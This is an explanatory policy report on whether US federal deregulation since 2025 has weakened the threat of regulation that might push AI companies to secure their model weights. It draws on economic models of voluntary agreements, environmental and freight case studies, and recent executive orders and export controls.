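# Is there still a credible threat of regulation behind AI lab security in the United States? Federal deregulation, preemption and national security powers since 2025

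## What is a regulatory threat, and why would AI lab security need one?

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, and they largely decide for themselves how well to guard them. Congress has passed no law that sets a security standard for AI developers. Companies in other industries have often regulated themselves because they expected a law if they did not, but it is less clear that US AI companies still have reason to expect one. Since January 2025 the federal government has withdrawn its own AI rules and moved against state AI rules. But in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to one company's newest models with a single letter.

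### What there is to steal

Lab security means protecting an AI developer's models, secrets and systems against theft, tampering and insider threats. ("Lab" is the industry's term for such a company.) The most valuable thing to protect is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits the data. The result is a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has enough computing power can run the model.

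In April 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), compared stealing a model's weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint. The comparison is fair, because stealing weights lets the thief skip the equivalent of the alloys, foundry and years of testing that someone with only the drawings of a jet engine would still need.

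*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, gives rough figures for the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Press and industry estimates put the training cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than ten trillion words of output. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

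The cost of running a model can grow, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stays at about the GPT-4 level while developers use a hundred times more computing power each time a model is used. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year, and not the much larger cost of running the model. That cost would most deter a thief who wants to serve millions of customers. It would be less of a deterrent to a state that already owns data centres and wants the model for a limited number of intelligence or hacking operations.

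*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who stole a model could also strip out its safeguards and pass the unrestricted version on to others. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Such leaks show how easily weights spread once they are out, but provide little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal them from a guarded system, or whether anyone would find out if it did.

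Attackers can target developers' algorithmic insights as well as their model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Someone may be able to explain an insight in a conversation, so it is much harder to contain than a weights file of several terabytes.

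In distillation, a company trains its own model to imitate another company's model by using that model's answers, without ever accessing its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. Better security on the servers that hold the weights would not stop distillation, because the requests arrive through the same channels that paying customers use.

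### Why a company may spend too little

A company that tightens its security pays for all the hardware, guards and background checks, and its research slows because people who may not see each other's work get less done. If a foreign state steals the model anyway, the company bears only part of the loss. That part may be large. RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, and notes that developers have always had a commercial motive to protect them. But the theft could also wipe out years of a country's technological lead, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, and give a rival government a tool for cyberattacks. Those harms fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders.

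Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. As a hypothetical example, suppose a security upgrade costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a successful theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the upgrade saves it an average of $100 million a year, so a company that considers only its own finances will turn it down. If the theft would also cost everyone else $8 billion, the upgrade saves an average of $500 million a year in total, and the country would be better off with it.

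The general case works the same way. Let *s* be spending on security, *p(s)* the chance of theft at that level of spending, *L* the company's own loss and *H* the harm to others. The company picks the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s)L*, while the public would prefer the *s* that minimizes *s + p(s)(L + H)*. As long as each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, the public's preferred spending is higher than the company's whenever *H* is above zero, and the gap widens as *H* grows. *H* may be modest if the thief is a criminal who wants a ransom, but it could be many times *L* if the thief is a hostile state.

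The algebra does not show how wide the gap is in practice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) observes that incentives in AI safety can resemble those in information security, which economists have studied for two decades. It also notes that the standard model in that field, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), does not connect the best level of investment to the kind of market a company is in. That omission is serious for AI because a developer that slows its researchers down while its competitors do not may fall behind, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

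The best evidence of a security shortfall is expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models). In 2024 it concluded that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". This was a forecast, not the result of an audit.

Companies face obstacles besides money. They lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, each matched to a class of attacker. The top two require isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, staff vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel. Companies may be unable to take some of these measures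 without the government's help, even if pressure from Washington makes them willing.

### Rules, pledges and threats

A government that wants more security than the market supplies can impose a binding rule. The law then sets a standard, officials check whether companies meet it, and those that fall short face a penalty.

A voluntary pledge has only the company's reputation behind it. The company can word it as it likes and can usually withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to secure their model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

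A pledge backed by a threat lies between these. The company makes a promise, and the government signals that it will legislate, or use a power it already has, if the promise fails. That binding measure is the backstop. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test their systems for security before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also said that the administration was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The order came that October, but no legislation followed.

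It can be hard to tell from a pledge's text alone whether there is a regulatory threat behind it. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that set out voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves", but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

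Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the expectation that the state will legislate or intervene if companies fail to regulate themselves. "Hierarchy" means government by command, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, use the word for the decisions of legislatures and executives. The threat can come early, when the prospect of legislation first pushes an industry to organise itself, or late, when the government announces that it will step in as a last resort. Companies may regulate themselves to forestall a law. Whether they do depends, according to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, on how likely they think the government is to act and on what it would do. A threat is credible when the companies it targets believe that the government would carry it out.

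In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) described a closely related idea, the enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base, moves up to warnings and civil penalties, and keeps criminal penalties or the loss of a licence for the top. Persuasion works because companies can see that the regulator is able and willing to escalate. The shadow of hierarchy extends that logic to cases where the stronger measures may be laws that nobody has yet passed.

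### Who could make a threat

The president directs federal agencies, but an executive order can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the government power over it. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. It left the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

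Some of those powers are considerable. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires no public rulemaking. It used such a letter against Anthropic in June 2026, a step that the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require information from industry. President Biden used it in his now-defunct 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, to make developers of the largest models report how they protected their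 weights.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, can write security terms into its contracts and buy elsewhere if a company refuses them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Justice Department can prosecute thieves, and in early 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing the company's AI secrets. Such a prosecution punishes the thief but puts no duty on the company that lost the secrets.

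Congress has the widest powers. It can set a security standard, create a regulator to enforce it and back it with fines or a licensing requirement. It can also override state laws, which is called preemption. Without passing a law, its committees can hold hearings and compel testimony, and individual members can write to companies with questions. Banks and Grassley asked the nine companies how many people had access to their weights, whether they could keep Chinese attackers out, and whether they would tell the government about a theft. Their letter set a deadline for answers but no penalty for failing to reply.

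States can regulate companies that do business within their borders, and their attorneys general can sue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. A state's threat lasts only as long as Congress does not preempt the state's law and the courts uphold it.

Courts can act only once someone brings a case. A judge or jury can then make a careless company pay damages, and that prospect may worry a company as much as a regulator would. But judges can also block an agency's order or strike down a state law, so a company that objects to either may sue to get rid of it.

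### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
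- 22 April 2026: A House committee unanimously backs the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as the think tank CNAS (2026) records.
- 29 April 2026: Senators Banks and Grassley write to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering its Mythos and Fable models.
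- 30 June 2026: Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the controls, DW reports.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: The White House says the six will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports.

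## When does a threat of regulation change what companies do?

Much of the research on regulatory threats comes from environmental policy. Since the early 1990s governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with polluting companies, many of them in Europe, often while holding a tax or a law in reserve. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, mention German energy companies that made agreements under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian companies that faced a tax on packaging. These examples show that companies make promises under threat, but not whether they keep them.

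### Paper and PVC

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared environmental self-regulation in two European industries, paper and PVC (a plastic used in pipes and window frames). They looked at both what the companies promised and what resulted, and found that the threat of legislation had made the companies willing to regulate themselves.

Héritier and Eckert also found that the threat of legislation weakened once the companies had forestalled a law, and that it was still weak while they carried out their promises. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. Paper mills, for instance, can use waste paper as a raw material, so they have a reason to collect it whether or not a law is coming. But even a weak threat seems to have mattered. Héritier and Lehmkuhl write in their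 summary of the study that the agreements needed at least that much government pressure, and that monitoring by campaign groups was no substitute.

The comparison covers only two industries, and because both faced a threat of regulation, it cannot show what either would have done without one. The change over time is the more useful finding for lab security, because a company has to pay for guards, vetting and isolated hardware every year for as long as it has something worth stealing. The threat that led it to sign a pledge may have faded by the second year.

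### A threat that backfired

In a companion paper, *Self-Regulation by Associations*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) ask whether an industry always needs a credible threat before it will organise itself, or only when the rules would leave some companies worse off than others. The rules would have had such unequal effects in European freight, where a credible threat seems to have made things worse. In *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Meyer (2012) reconstructed the case partly from 18 interviews.

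In the early 1990s, European freight travelled in many incompatible kinds of container. The standard international shipping container did little to solve this, because European pallets do not fit neatly inside it. A group of companies that combined rail and road transport began meeting in a committee of CEN, a European standards body, to design a better container. By May 1997 they had provisionally agreed on one that could hold up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held at most 25.

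In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Companies would still be free to ignore it, but the Commission hinted at further legislation if they did. It never explained what that legislation would be. Rumours spread that governments would give tax breaks to companies that adopted the new container, or that the old ones would be withdrawn from the market after a few years. According to Meyer, the industry found the threat very credible because the Commission had wide powers over transport and its transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on companies.

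Road hauliers, barge operators and short-sea shippers had mostly stayed out of the committee because taking part was expensive, but they got involved once the standard might become compulsory. The barge operators complained that many of their boats would fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four. The committee lost its majority for the design, and CEN never called a vote. Hauliers and deep-sea shippers persuaded the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to drop the proposal from its agenda. The European Parliament supported the proposal but, at the shippers' urging, made the container too narrow for pallets. Then a reshuffle at the Commission strengthened officials who disliked the idea, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

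Meyer gives two reasons why a threat of regulation can hinder a voluntary scheme. The threat raises the stakes, so companies that had ignored the scheme join in to protect themselves, and a larger group with more varied interests finds it harder to agree. A government also usually needs the consent of other bodies to carry out its threat, which gives the scheme's opponents new places to block it. On this account, the Commission's credibility was part of the problem, because opponents would not have fought a threat they considered empty.

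The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Six years passed between the provisional agreement and the Commission's threat without the industry adopting the container, so the scheme might have failed even without the threat. A container standard is also unusual because it is useful only if everyone adopts the same one, whereas an AI company can restrict access to its model weights without its rivals' agreement. Meyer's mechanism should therefore matter most if the federal government asks the whole industry to write a common security standard and then tries to make it law, and much less when an official threatens a single company. Meyer argues only that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to succeed, not that government should leave industry alone.

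### What a company weighs

Economists often treat a pledge made under threat of regulation as a bargain. In the model in Segerson and Miceli (1997), *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a regulator and a polluter negotiate over how much the polluter will clean up. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The polluter will accept a deal only if it costs no more than the law's expected cost, which is the law's cost multiplied by the probability that it passes. With a single company, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to taking their chances with the legislature. The more likely the law is, the more the company agrees to clean up. If the law is likely enough, the deal can reach the level of clean-up that is best for society, though it may still fall short. A journal article, Segerson and Miceli (1998), *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, develops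 the idea further, and later work on such threats often starts from it.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to spend more on security. Let *c* be the cost of the security the government wants and *b* the company's private benefit from it, such as fewer losses to thieves. Let *K* be what a government mandate would cost the company. The chance of a mandate is *p₀* if the company holds back and *p₁* if it complies. Holding back then costs the company *p₀K* on average, while complying costs *c − b + p₁K*. Complying is at least as cheap when

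*c ≤ (p₀ − p₁)K + b*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the security costs $200 million, a mandate would cost the company $600 million, and the private benefit is $50 million. With no threat, the company would not spend $200 million to gain $50 million. The table shows what happens under four threats.

| Situation | Chance of a mandate if the company holds back | Chance if it complies | Value of complying | Does $200m of security pay? |
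|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat that compliance mostly removes | 40% | 10% | $230m | Yes |
| Weak threat | 5% | 0% | $80m | No |
| Threat that compliance does not affect | 20% | 20% | $50m | No |
| Strong threat to a group of five, one of which complies | 40% | 34% | $86m | No |

A company's reason to comply depends on how far it can lower the chance of a mandate by doing so. A 20% chance that stays the same whatever the company does gives it less reason to comply than a 5% chance it can reduce. With these figures, the company has to lower the chance by at least 25 percentage points before the spending pays.

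A weaker threat can be enough when security benefits the company more. If security were worth $150 million to the company, investing voluntarily would make sense if it lowered the odds of a mandate by about eight points. This fits Héritier and Eckert's finding that market incentives affected how well the two industries performed. The cost of the mandate matters too. If the law would require only the same $200 million of security, the company would have to lower the odds by 75 points, and it would usually do better to wait. A threat works best when the mandate would be clearly more burdensome than the voluntary version, for example because it came with licences, inspections and delays.

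The formula leaves some things out. A company that has already improved its security would probably find a mandate cheaper to meet, which makes improving voluntarily a little more attractive than the formula implies. The formula also treats the chance of a mandate as fixed, but companies can lobby to lower it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the chance of a law as depending on a contest between an environmental lobby and the polluters' lobby. If an AI company could cut the chance of a mandate from 40% to 10% with $30 million of lobbying, it would have little reason to spend $200 million on security to get the same reduction.

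A more likely law also doesn't always lead to more voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, model an industry that can forestall a law by voluntarily doing enough that campaigning for the law is no longer worth the cost. Their model assumes that the industry's costs rise with the square of what it does. Suppose a campaign costs 4% of what the campaigners would gain from the full legal requirement. If the bill would have a 5% chance of passing, the industry can prevent the campaign by doing a fifth of what the law would demand, which is worth the cost. At a 50% chance, it would have to do 92%, which is not worth the cost when the bill could easily fail, so it does nothing. At 95%, it would have to do about 96%, but this is worth the cost because a campaign would almost certainly get the law passed.

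Lyon and Maxwell also show that companies may do more when they are unsure how strong the threat is. They offer this as a reason some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. A group of 28 large companies had committed to a 4% cut by 2006. An AI company that improves its security while Washington is deregulating could likewise be preparing for a law it expects from a later government. It could also have reasons unrelated to government, so the improvement alone is poor evidence of a regulatory threat.

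### Leaving it to the others

Governments often threaten a whole industry with regulation. This creates a free-rider problem, because a company that does nothing still escapes regulation if its competitors do enough to prevent it.

In the table's last row, five identical companies face a 40% chance of a mandate, and each one that complies lowers that chance by six percentage points. If all five comply, each spends $200 million on security, gets the $50 million benefit and still has a 10% chance of losing $600 million, for an average cost of $210 million. If none complies, the average cost is $240 million each, so all five would be better off if they all complied. But if only four comply, the fifth faces a 16% chance of a mandate, at an average cost of $96 million. Because each company has the same incentive to hold back, none of them complies.

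Free-riding does not always ruin a voluntary scheme. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical firms, each of which emits ten units of pollution and earns $100. A regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not make the cut voluntarily, a tax of $4 a unit will leave each with $64. If they share the cut, each earns $96. If only one firm cuts emissions, the other still earns $100, but the firm that cuts earns $84, which is more than it would earn under the tax.

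Each firm would like the other to do the work. But if one refuses, the other earns more by cleaning up alone ($84) than by paying the tax ($64), so one firm meets the whole target and the other does nothing. Under a tougher target, where emissions have to fall to 12 units, a firm that cleans up alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, and both firms may do nothing. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved.

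In Dawson and Segerson's example, one firm's decision determines whether the tax comes, whereas no single company's decision determines the outcome in the example with five AI companies. Security is also unlike pollution, where one firm's extra clean-up can make up for another's emissions because only the total matters to the regulator. One AI company's extra security does not protect a competitor's weights, and it may even lead thieves to try the competitor instead. If several companies have models of similar quality, a foreign intelligence service needs to steal from only one of them.

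A government can reduce free-riding by threatening each company separately. If only the companies that hold back face the mandate, each company can lower its own odds of facing it from 40% to 10%, which makes the spending worthwhile again. The government then needs a power it can use against one company at a time and a way to tell which companies have complied.

### Four tests for a threat

Threats can come from legislators or from agencies. In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2006) examined ten cases in which legislators used the prospect of a law to change behaviour. Halfteck classifies some threats as explicit and others as implicit, and some companies act in anticipation. Halfteck points out that every such threat also contains a promise to drop the law if the companies do what the legislators want.

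Agencies make threats through speeches, warning letters and private meetings. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends the practice for fast-changing industries. He argues that a formal rule might fix the law for years based on facts that are still poorly understood, while doing nothing would give up public oversight at an important time. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that this is a false choice, since an agency can investigate, hold workshops or use emergency procedures to make a rule. Halfteck also concludes against rule by threat because it lets legislators get their way without a majority, a presidential signature or judicial review. These are strong objections to governing by threat, but they don't show that threats fail to change what companies do.

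Under the formula, whether a threat to AI companies is likely to improve their security depends on four things. The government needs the legal power to act and the will to do so despite the drawbacks. Together, these determine how likely a mandate is if companies hold back. The threat also has to be conditional, meaning that companies that comply are spared, and this determines how much compliance lowers the odds of a mandate. Finally, the threat has to target lab security, because otherwise spending on security won't affect those odds.

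A regulator with doubtful legal authority can still change what a small company does if the company wants to avoid a fight. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", among them customers' right to use the applications of their choice. The agency had no formal rule requiring this, but it opened an investigation into Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Madison River settled and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 without admitting that the agency had any authority over the matter. Comcast, a much larger company, went to court, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the agency lacked jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The leading AI companies can also afford to challenge a doubtful power in court, and they have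 more reason to do so when complying would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

A government with clear legal power may still be unwilling to use it. Passing a law takes time and votes, and officials who want American companies to stay ahead of China may hesitate to slow them down. According to Halfteck, a threat can still be believable if legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or are angry enough to act even if it hurts them. Threats of very severe penalties are the hardest to believe. Daniels (2012) discusses such "regulatory nukes", including school closures under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal education law. Closing a school also hurts its pupils, so a failing school has some reason to think it will stay open. Division within government is a further problem, as Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect a company to change the terms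 in its own favour more easily when it answers to several authorities with different aims.

It is easy to overlook whether a threat depends on what companies do, because a government that acts often can seem threatening even if its actions have little to do with their behaviour. Innes and Sam (2008) describe two voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the agency told companies that joining would bring "no relief from normal enforcement attention", and that staying out would bring no special scrutiny. Only the later Performance Track programme explicitly rewarded companies for joining, by letting them report less often and giving them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits. A promise to spare companies that comply is also credible only to the extent that the government body making it controls the others that might regulate them.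 A congressional committee, for example, cannot promise that a state will not pass its own law. And if an agency uses its powers arbitrarily, companies may fear it a great deal without learning that better security would protect them.

A threat can have all of these features and still concern something other than the theft of model weights. Suppose the government threatens to restrict companies whose models Chinese competitors have copied through distillation. The companies would watch their customers more closely and block suspicious accounts, but they would have little reason to vet their staff or isolate the servers that hold their weights. A threat over exports, or over the terms on which the military can use a model, may likewise be highly effective without improving security against theft.

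### What the government can see and what companies want

The government can reward good security only if it can recognise it. If officials cannot tell a well-defended company from one with an impressive policy document, a company can spend much less than $200 million on such a document and reduce the odds of regulation by the same amount. In a survey of voluntary environmental programmes quoted by Lyon and Maxwell, Alberini and Segerson (2002) conclude that such programmes can work when they combine a credible threat with "a reliable means of monitoring success". Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect governments to have less control over companies in technically complex fields, which are also the fields where governments most depend on the companies' expertise.

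Wu sees an advantage in threats when an agency does not yet know the facts. One of his examples is a Federal Trade Commission warning to clothing retailers. Brito, who corrects some details of Wu's account, writes that in January 2010 the agency sent letters to 78 retailers whose "bamboo" clothes it suspected were really rayon, apparently without evidence about the particular clothes. But the agency could have bought a shirt and had a laboratory test the fibre. AI lab security is much harder to check from outside. A company that has suffered no known theft may have excellent defences, or it may have been lucky, or a thief may have got in unnoticed. Outside auditors could help if they actually attack a company's defences and tell the government what they find. If they only check whether the company has written procedures, officials would still know little about how well it is defended.

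The other difficulty is that the formula assumes companies want to avoid a mandate. Meyer criticises the literature on the shadow of hierarchy for making the same assumption, noting that companies sometimes ask for laws that would give them an advantage over competitors. Some of the rail and road companies that designed the new container may have been happy to see it become compulsory, and some AI companies have asked for regulation too. For a company that expects to gain from a mandate, *K* is negative, so it has no reason to spend more on security to forestall one. It may still have good security, because a company that already meets a standard gains most when its competitors have to meet it too.

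## Has federal deregulation given the threat away?

When President Trump took office in January 2025, two binding federal measures dealt directly with the security of model weights. By mid-May, neither had any practical effect. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights, and an export rule from his last days in office had set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

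### Two measures dropped

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which required agencies to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. The reports required by Biden's order would have given officials some idea of which companies had good security, although a duty to report does not oblige a company to improve its security.

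The export rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes its wide exemptions. The rule did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights to most places without applying for a licence, but they could store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions. These conditions were probably the closest the federal government had come to a binding security standard for weights, though they did not cover servers in the United States.

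Companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it did not complete the legal steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

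The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their shipments of chips and model weights against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute. A different administration could decide to enforce the rule within that time. Still, this is a clear case of a government having the power to regulate without the will to use it, since the rule stayed on the books for 18 months while the responsible department publicly refused to apply it.

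Commerce finally rescinded the rule in November 2026, when its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the same document, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. It also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. All this took effect on the day of publication, with public comment to follow. So the administration will write binding rules about AI quickly when it wants to keep chips from China, but none of these restrictions requires an American lab to protect its weights.

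### Help without obligations

Executive Order 14179 also called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes it as a plan to remove "onerous regulations".

The plan does have a short passage on protecting AI companies, which recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. Elsewhere it calls for new technical standards for high-security data centres to be used for military and intelligence work.

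This help could be valuable, but a company that turned it down would lose only the help. The plan sets no deadline for better security and mentions no consequences for developers that do nothing. In December 2025, Trump went further with an order against state AI laws.

### The order Trump would not sign

Attitudes in Washington changed in the spring of 2026, largely because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in early May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Meanwhile, officials from several departments were negotiating an executive order. The draft would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for vetting by national security agencies up to 90 days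 before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Trump's adviser David Sacks all spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

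Some in the industry also raised narrower objections. They asked why the Treasury would lead the work on software vulnerabilities, and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to say which objection mattered most, but Trump's public explanation fits the account that he worried about slowing companies down.

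The draft would have set up a voluntary scheme, and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* points out that it would not have created an official licensing regime. If the president hesitates over a voluntary scheme because of China, companies have some reason to doubt that he would impose a compulsory one.

But Trump signed a version of the order 12 days later. The last-minute lobbying had weakened it, mainly by cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called this a "minor win for the tech industry" in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He considered the order otherwise substantially the same as the earlier drafts, including parts that the industry had complained about.

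### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 1, which sets out policy, commits the government to protecting American ingenuity and intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This is as close as the order comes to addressing lab security. No later section requires an agency to ensure that AI companies guard their models. Section 2 is mostly about defending the government's own networks. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate to find and fix software flaws.

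Under section 3(a), agencies develop classified tests of a frontier model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian standards body, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the classified criteria. The tests do not measure how well a developer protects its model, and a developer whose model crosses the threshold has no new duty to secure its weights.

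Under 3(b), agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government's access is subject to requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality. As written, these requirements protect the developer's secrets only during the review.

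The disclaimer in section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 may be "construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of new models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme, but the disclaimer does not stop it from using another law. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the language more broadly, saying it "explicitly prohibits" licensing. A rule on how companies must store their weights would arguably fall outside the disclaimer, unless it required companies to get permission to develop or release a model.

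Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 includes two clauses that are standard in executive orders but matter here. One preserves all the powers agencies already have by law. The other provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue to hold the administration to its disclaimer.

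### A framework on private terms

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August 2026 a White House official said they had finished on time, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

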